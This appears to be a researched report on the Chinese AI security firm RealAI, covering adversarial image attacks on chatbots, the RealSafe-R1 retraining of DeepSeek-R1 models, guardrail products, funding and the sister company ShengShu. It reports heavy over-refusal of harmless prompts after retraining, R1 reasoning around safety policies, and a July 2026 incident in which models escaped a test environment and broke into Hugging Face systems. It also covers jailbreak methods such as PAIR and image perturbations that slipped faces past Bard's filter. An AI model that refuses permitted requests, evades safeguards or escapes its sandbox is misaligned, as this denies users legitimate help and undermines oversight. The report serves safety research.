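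| Chatbot | Main object wrong (%) | Refused to answer (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard (Google) | 22 | 5 | 73 |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 26 | 30 | 44 |
| GPT-4V (OpenAI) | 45 | 0 | 55 |
| ERNIE Bot (Baidu) | 86 | 0 | 14 |

None of the four misidentified the main object in more than 4 percent of the unaltered pictures, so the alterations caused nearly all the errors. Dong and colleagues ranked Bard the most robust, but with only 100 pictures, the four-point gap between Bard and Bing Chat could easily be chance. Bing Chat often refused because it detected noise in the picture, and refusing is arguably the right response to a tampered image.

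The paper's claim that Bard's safeguards were easy to evade has weaker support. Bard was meant to reject pictures of people. At the same limit on changes to the image, the attack got only 4 to 8 percent of faces past this check. Doubling the limit raised the figure to 7 percent on one set of photographs and 38 percent on another with lower resolution. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists' attack on ChatGPT shows how criminals can use weak spots* repeated the claim, but also quoted an anonymous researcher who complained that most papers in the field were about attacks and very few about defence.

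These figures describe products from September and October 2023 and can't be applied to current models. Later researchers have used them mainly as early evidence of a general weakness. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites the 22 percent result to show that a closed commercial model with good text filters could still be manipulated through images.

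### Retraining DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 as an open model that anyone could download. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rates the model's built-in safety as moderate by the standards of leading models, and higher when it runs with the company's risk-control system. A business that runs its own copy of the model has to provide its own controls. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe prompts.

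In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by retraining. Three of the six authors, including both lead authors, list RealAI as an affiliation, each alongside a university. The team retrained five of R1's "distilled" versions rather than the full model. DeepSeek had trained these smaller models, which had between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, on R1's output.

The researchers had noticed that R1 often recognised the danger of a request in its reasoning and then helped anyway. They therefore gave R1 harmful prompts and told it to look for clear legal or ethical risks while thinking, and to refuse if it found any. After discarding responses without an explicit refusal, they had 15,000 examples, 10,000 from direct requests and 5,000 from jailbreaks. They then trained each smaller model to reproduce the reasoning and the refusal. One pass through the data in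 batches of 128 takes only about 117 updates.

The researchers used R1's own reasoning to protect the models' other abilities. Earlier safety data consisted mostly of short refusals, and training a reasoning model on them tends to disrupt its reasoning. The researchers also tried giving R1 detailed written safety policies, but it sometimes got around them by reasoning that a dangerous request belonged in a less restricted category. The simpler instruction, applied only to clearly harmful prompts, worked better.

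The table shows results for two of the five sizes, before and after retraining. The first three rows measure how far the model complied with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other rows are percentages.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, no jailbreak | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests, PAIR jailbreak | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
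| Harmful requests, PAP jailbreak | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Harmful prompts from real users, fully refused | 63.6 | 88.0 | 49.6 | 67.8 |
| Safe prompts, fully answered | 90.0 | 9.6 | 94.0 | 79.2 |
| School and competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 93.7 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Olympiad-level mathematics (AIME 2024) | 62.2 | 59.1 | 73.6 | 70.1 |
| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 47.9 | 49.3 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
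| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 34.3 | 30.7 | 53.0 | 52.4 |

Safety improved a great deal on every measure, including against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until the target model answers it. But the 32B model still fully answered 31.8 percent of the harmful prompts from real users.

Reasoning held up fairly well. Programming scores fell by 0.6 to 3.6 points across all five model sizes, while mathematics and science scores rose in some cases and fell in others. The AIME mathematics test has only 30 problems, so a three-point drop is about one problem.

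The serious drawback of retraining was that the models refused more harmless requests. The share of safe prompts that the 7B model fully answered fell from 90 percent to 9.6 percent, which hardly fits Zhang and colleagues' description of a "slight increase" in refusals. These prompts come from XSTest, which deliberately uses innocent questions that sound dangerous, so the model would not refuse everyday questions at anything like this rate. The larger models did better, but even the 32B version refused a question about how best to carry out a risky plan.

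The likely cause is the training data, in which every prompt was harmful and every answer was a refusal. The paper acknowledges this and proposes adding harmless examples. SafeChain, a rival method tested on the 8B model, fully answered 97.6 percent of the safe prompts, against 56.8 percent for RealSafe-R1, but fully refused only 25 percent of the unsafe ones, against 87 percent. The better choice may differ between a bank's help desk and a public chatbot for teenagers.

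### A red-team model and guardrails

By August 2026 RealAI was selling two products to protect large models, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *这个团队给AI大模型装“护栏”* (2026). One was a red-team model, an AI system that attacks mainstream language models to find their weaknesses. The other was a set of guardrails to keep a customer's model within the rules and its answers reliable. The newspaper says the products address problems including invented facts, bias, data leaks and malicious instructions inserted by outsiders. It gives no success rates for either product and doesn't explain how they work.

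The red-team model continues the testing that RealSafe, the company's 2020 platform, did on image classifiers. Automating the attacks makes sense because a human tester can try only a limited number of phrasings, and PAIR and the R1 jailbreaks had already shown that one language model can find another's weak points.

Unlike retraining, a guardrail needs no access to the model's weights, and it can cover several models from different suppliers. Liu Yan, founder of the AI security start-up Hongdouye, told Li that a model developer's own safeguards protect only that developer's models, which leaves an opening for independent companies. But a guardrail that screens text has to classify it as safe or unsafe, so attackers can look for inputs that it misjudges. A strict guardrail will also block harmless requests, as RealSafe-R1 did.

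AI agents, which can use software and act without a person approving each step, need more protection than this. Li describes four kinds: testing before use, screening of inputs and outputs, limits on what the agent may access or change, and monitoring of what it does. RealAI's red-team model is for testing, and its guardrails are for screening. Beijing Youth Daily doesn't mention a RealAI product for limiting or monitoring agents.

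### Tian Tian on control

Tian's commercial argument is that safety decides whether AI gets used for important work. In 2024 he told TMTPOST that large models had very few typical applications in "serious" settings because of safety concerns, and that nobody would trust them there until developers had solved the problem of control. In the 北京日报 article he writes that some companies were afraid to use large models until RealAI had tested and strengthened them. *AI安全技术公司瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (可, 2026) reports that the company plans to use its 2026 funding to bring large models into critical business operations.

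This argument has some merit, since a bank can't hand decisions to a system that a stranger can redirect with a well-chosen sentence. But Liu's experience of selling AI security suggests that adoption often comes first and creates the demand for safety. She told Li that many Chinese companies were not yet using AI in their operations, so they had no reason to budget for its security. An engineer in the same article compared such spending to preventive medicine, which people neglect until they fall ill. Tian and Liu both have a commercial interest in their claims, and neither provides figures to support them.

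At RealBelieve's launch, Tian also argued that progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would require a comprehensive safety system. "If we don't address AI safety now, we may not get another chance," he warned. He said that the AI researchers Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton also considered the matter extremely urgent, and that companies which pushed ahead recklessly could put all of humanity at risk.

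RealAI's published work is mostly about misuse and reliability. Fake detection and RealSafe-R1 address cases where a person uses AI to do harm, and the Bard study examines reliability under attack. None of them tests whether a capable model would deceive its developers, resist correction or pursue aims of its own. R1's tendency to reason its way around safety policies comes closest to such behavior, but R1 did so to satisfy a user's request.

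Li recounts an incident of the other kind from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Tools for testing and restricting agents could help prevent such incidents, and a company with RealAI's experience of attacking models might be well placed to build them. Tian's recent examples involve more physical dangers, such as a robot injuring someone because it can't cope with an unusual situation. He told Beijing Youth Daily that RealAI would continue its safety research as robots developed and release new products when the time was right.

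## Investors, customers and a second company, 2018 to 2026

RealAI is a private company, and most public information about its finances comes from announcements of investments that omit exact sums. By 2024 it had completed four funding rounds, according to the investment-data company Preqin, which gives no dates or amounts for the early ones. The four may or may not include a strategic investment that RealAI announced in April 2024. The current investors Preqin lists are T-Capital, Casstar Capital and Baidu Ventures, the venture-capital arm of the search company Baidu.

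Craft puts RealAI's value at 2 billion yuan on 9 July 2021, or about $300 million at the exchange rate of the time. A private company has no share price, so a figure like this normally comes from a funding round:

$$V = \frac{I}{s}$$

Here $I$ is the amount that new investors pay and $s$ is the share of the company that they get for it. A valuation of 2 billion yuan could mean that they paid 200 million for a tenth of RealAI or 100 million for a twentieth. Craft gives neither number and doesn't name a round, so there is no way to check the valuation or work out how much cash RealAI received. Such figures also tend to overstate a company's value, because new investors often get extra rights, such as being first in line for repayment if someone buys the company. These rights make their shares worth more than the founders' shares, but the formula values all shares equally. The 2 billion yuan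 is at best a rough guide to RealAI's size in 2021.

### The rounds of 2024 and 2026

In April 2024 RealAI announced a strategic round whose investors included the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the city's government set up to support local AI companies. The announcement does not include the amount. RealAI planned to spend the money on developing its general AI security products and selling large models that customers could control.

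RealAI made its next announcement on 21 July 2026, saying it had completed two rounds, B1 and B2, together worth "several hundred million yuan" (数亿元). Chinese companies often use this phrase when they don't want to publish a figure, and it could mean anything from about 200 million to 900 million. 可 and 投中网 reported the news in nearly identical words, so they evidently worked from the same company statement and don't confirm each other. Neither gives a valuation, the split between the two rounds or the size of any investor's stake.

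Both name the same six investors and add that there were others:

- Xinglian Capital (星连资本)
- a digital-trade fund belonging to China Merchants Group (招商局集团)
- Zhuoyuan Asia (卓源亚洲)
- Zhuoyuan Capital (卓源资本)
- Fudi Venture Capital (福迪创投)
- the Shuimu Tsinghua Alumni Seed Fund (水木清华校友种子基金)

RealAI has taken state-backed money at least twice, from the city in 2024 and from China Merchants, a conglomerate owned by China's central government, in 2026. These investments alone don't make it a state-controlled company, because control depends on how much of it the funds hold. The alumni fund is another tie to Tsinghua, although its investment came from the university's graduates and not the university itself.

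RealAI said it would use the 2026 money to develop and sell safe, trustworthy large-model systems. The statement does not include fake detection, which Beijing Daily describes as RealAI's core business. Investors were apparently backing the market RealAI hoped to open up more than the one it already had.

The names of RealAI's funding rounds also suggest slow growth. Companies usually call their first large investment Series A and the next one Series B. Preqin still classed RealAI as a Series A company after the 2024 investment, and the company's B rounds came eight years after its founding. But these names are only a convention, and a company with paying customers may have less need to raise money.

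### Who pays RealAI

RealAI's customers are mostly large institutions, many of them part of the Chinese state. Preqin names three state-controlled companies: the oil company PetroChina, the construction group China Electric Construction, and State Grid, which runs most of the country's electricity network. Other accounts mention ministries and banks without naming them. Notrice reports that RealAI's "policy large model", presumably a language model for questions about government policy, was in use in Beijing, but doesn't identify the department using it.

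The three named companies may have bought something other than AI security. Preqin's list of RealAI's products includes financial risk control, financial management software and predictive maintenance, which an electricity network or an oil company could use to forecast machine failures from sensor data. Craft lists RealAI's markets as finance, industry and public safety. RealAI's 2025 recruitment notice no longer mentions industry and instead lists government, finance, education and security, though the company may still have had industrial customers.

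The published customer counts do not agree very well.

| Date | Source | Count | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Preqin | More than 300 companies | Finance, energy, manufacturing and other fields |
| April 2024 | Notrice | Over 300 "leading enterprises" | Two security product lines; includes ministries and banks |
| June 2024 | TMTPOST | Over 100 clients | Government, finance and other sectors |
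| 2025 | RealAI | "Hundreds" of customers | Includes ministries and state-owned companies |

Tian gave TMTPOST the June figure of over 100 clients. That figure and the 300 from April could both be true, but a chief executive would be unlikely to choose the smaller number two months after his company had announced the larger, so the two may count different things. Notrice attributes all 300 clients to the security lines, which protect large models and detect AI-generated content, whereas Preqin's figure seems to cover the whole business, including risk control and maintenance. If Preqin is right, the company could have had about 100 security clients and 300 clients in total. Alternatively, the higher count may include past customers and free trials. The 2025 figure is too vague to show whether the business had grown.

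The number of customers matters because it affects how much each would have to spend to cover RealAI's costs. Preqin reports that the company had more than 300 employees in 2024, over 45 percent of them with master's degrees. If each employee cost 400,000 yuan a year in pay, insurance and office space, staff alone would cost 120 million yuan a year. To cover this, the average customer would have to spend 400,000 yuan a year if there were 300 paying customers, or 1.2 million if there were 100. A software licence with some support could plausibly bring in 400,000 yuan, but an average of 1.2 million would require many large contracts. None of these sources gives RealAI's revenue, so we can't tell from the customer counts whether it covers its costs.

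Even on the higher figure, RealAI had about one employee for every customer, which is a lot for a company selling a standard product and more typical of one that adapts its software to each buyer. The recruitment notice also suggests custom work. It advertises for project managers and for engineers to design solutions before a sale, and it requires "algorithm scientists", who must have doctorates, to accept postings at a site in Guangxi, a region in southern China. Such work can pay well, but it grows only as fast as the company can hire. A guardrail that runs unchanged in front of many customers' models would be much cheaper to supply, which may be part of why large-model security attracts RealAI's investors.

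Contract notices would be better evidence than any of these counts. Chinese ministries and state-owned companies generally have to put large purchases out to tender and publish the winner and the price, so a list of the tenders RealAI has won would show who bought what and for how much.

RealAI's official standing probably helps it with such buyers. In September 2022, according to Preqin, it became a national "little giant", a title that China's industry ministry gives to smaller companies with strong specialised technology. The title is an outside judgement of the company, though not a test of its products. Notrice calls RealAI a "creator and practitioner of security standards" for the whole AI industry, but doesn't name any standards. RealAI did help write the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's 2020 security framework, but that document is advice to the industry,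 not a standard that companies can be certified against.

### ShengShu

In March 2023 a second company, the video-generation software maker ShengShu Technology, came out of the same research group. Its founders were scientists from the Institute for AI, according to Caixin's *New Funding Flows in for China Startup Rivaling OpenAI’s Sora* (2024). Dou (2026), in *Chinese AI Startup ShengShu Bags USD293 Million in Alibaba Cloud-Led Fundraiser*, names Zhu Jun as the founder. ShengShu launched its best-known product, the video generator Vidu, in April 2024, two months after OpenAI unveiled a similar model called Sora.

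Investors took to ShengShu quickly. The table lists four of its funding rounds.

| Date | Amount | Investors named |
|---|---|---|
| First round, undated | Not given; company valued at $100 million | Ant Group, Baidu Ventures, G&O Capital |
| March 2024 | Several hundred million yuan | Qiming Venture Partners, Delta Capital, Zhipu AI, Baidu Ventures |
| June 2024 | Several hundred million yuan | Baidu, Beijing's AI industry fund, ZGC Science City, Qiming Venture Partners |
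| April 2026 | Nearly 2 billion yuan ($293 million) | Alibaba Cloud, China Internet Investment Fund, TAL Education, Luminous Ventures, Baidu Ventures |

The first row comes from Zhang (2025), *Shengshu Technology Appoints Former ByteDance AI Executive as CEO*. The details in the second row come from a timeline that Caixin labels as AI-generated. Zhang dates the third round to April 2024 and gives its size as "millions of dollars". Caixin is the better source for that round because it reported it within a day of ShengShu's announcement on 5 June.

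ShengShu reached its Series B in three years, compared with eight for RealAI, and raised much more. If RealAI's two B rounds together raised between 300 million and 900 million yuan (about $44 million to $132 million at the exchange rate Dou uses), ShengShu's Series B was between two and seven times as large. It was also nearly equal to RealAI's entire 2021 valuation, according to Craft's figure.

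Part of the gap must reflect costs, since training a video model takes far more computing power than testing someone else's model. The rest probably reflects what investors expect to earn. ShengShu can sell Vidu to film studios, advertisers and game makers, and it now describes its goal as a "world model", an AI system that can predict how events unfold in the physical world as well as in video. A security company's sales depend on other companies adopting AI and becoming concerned about its risks.

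### How closely the two companies are connected

RealAI and ShengShu share at least two investors. Beijing's AI industry fund backed RealAI in April 2024 and was one of the two lead investors in ShengShu's June round. Baidu Ventures, which Preqin lists as a RealAI investor, was already a ShengShu shareholder before the 2026 round.

The two companies very probably shared a senior manager too. Tang Jiayu co-founded ShengShu and was its chief executive until March 2025, when Luo Yihang arrived from the cloud-computing business of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and Tang became president. In July 2021 a RealAI vice-president of the same name explained DeepReal to the press. Zhang's article does not cover Tang's earlier career, but it is unlikely that two different people called Tang Jiayu held senior posts at two companies from one research group.

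It is less clear whether RealAI helped set up ShengShu or owns part of it. Caixin and Dou trace ShengShu to the Institute for AI, and neither they nor Zhang name RealAI as an investor. That doesn't rule out a stake, because reports of a funding round usually list the new investors and leave out the original shareholders. On this evidence, the two companies share an origin and some backers, but it would be wrong to call ShengShu a subsidiary of RealAI.

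### Making fakes and catching them

The connection is awkward because the group's research now supports both RealAI, which sells protection against synthetic video, and a company whose increasingly convincing video makes RealAI's work harder. Vidu's January 2025 version could produce a clip in under ten seconds, according to Zhang. Dou reports that by April 2026 the latest version could generate up to 16 seconds of video with matching sound, several camera shots and dialogue in more than one language. A mismatch between voice and lips is no longer a reliable sign of a fake. Neither article connects Vidu with fraud.

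One worry is that the group profits from a problem it helps to cause. This is partly true, but forgers could use Vidu's many competitors if ShengShu closed. The other worry is a conflict of interest, because RealAI's detector has to label ShengShu's videos as fake while some investors own shares in both companies. An outsider could check for favouritism fairly easily by generating the same scenes with Vidu and with rival tools and comparing how often the detector catches each tool's videos.

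ShengShu could give RealAI material that other detector companies can't get. Samples from an unreleased generator would be useful because RealAI could train its detector on them before forgers had the tool. Once the generator is on sale, anyone can make samples. A shared watermark would be more useful still. A generator can hide a faint pattern of bits in every video, and software with the right key can read it. If the pattern has 32 bits, an unmarked video will match all of them by chance about once in $2^{32}$, or 4.3 billion, cases. Requiring a full match would nearly eliminate the false alarms that ordinary detectors produce, but compression damages some of the bits, so a practical system has to accept imperfect matches and somewhat more false alarms. A watermark wouldn't help against a forger who removes it or uses another company's generator.

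Neither company is known to have made such an arrangement. Still, the group benefited from working on both attack and defence, winning prizes for each at NIPS 2017.

The two companies' work may soon overlap in robotics as well. ShengShu has built Motus, a model for controlling robots, and says it is working with several robot makers on machines for factories, shops and homes. RealAI would want to test systems like Motus, given Tian's concern about robots injuring people.
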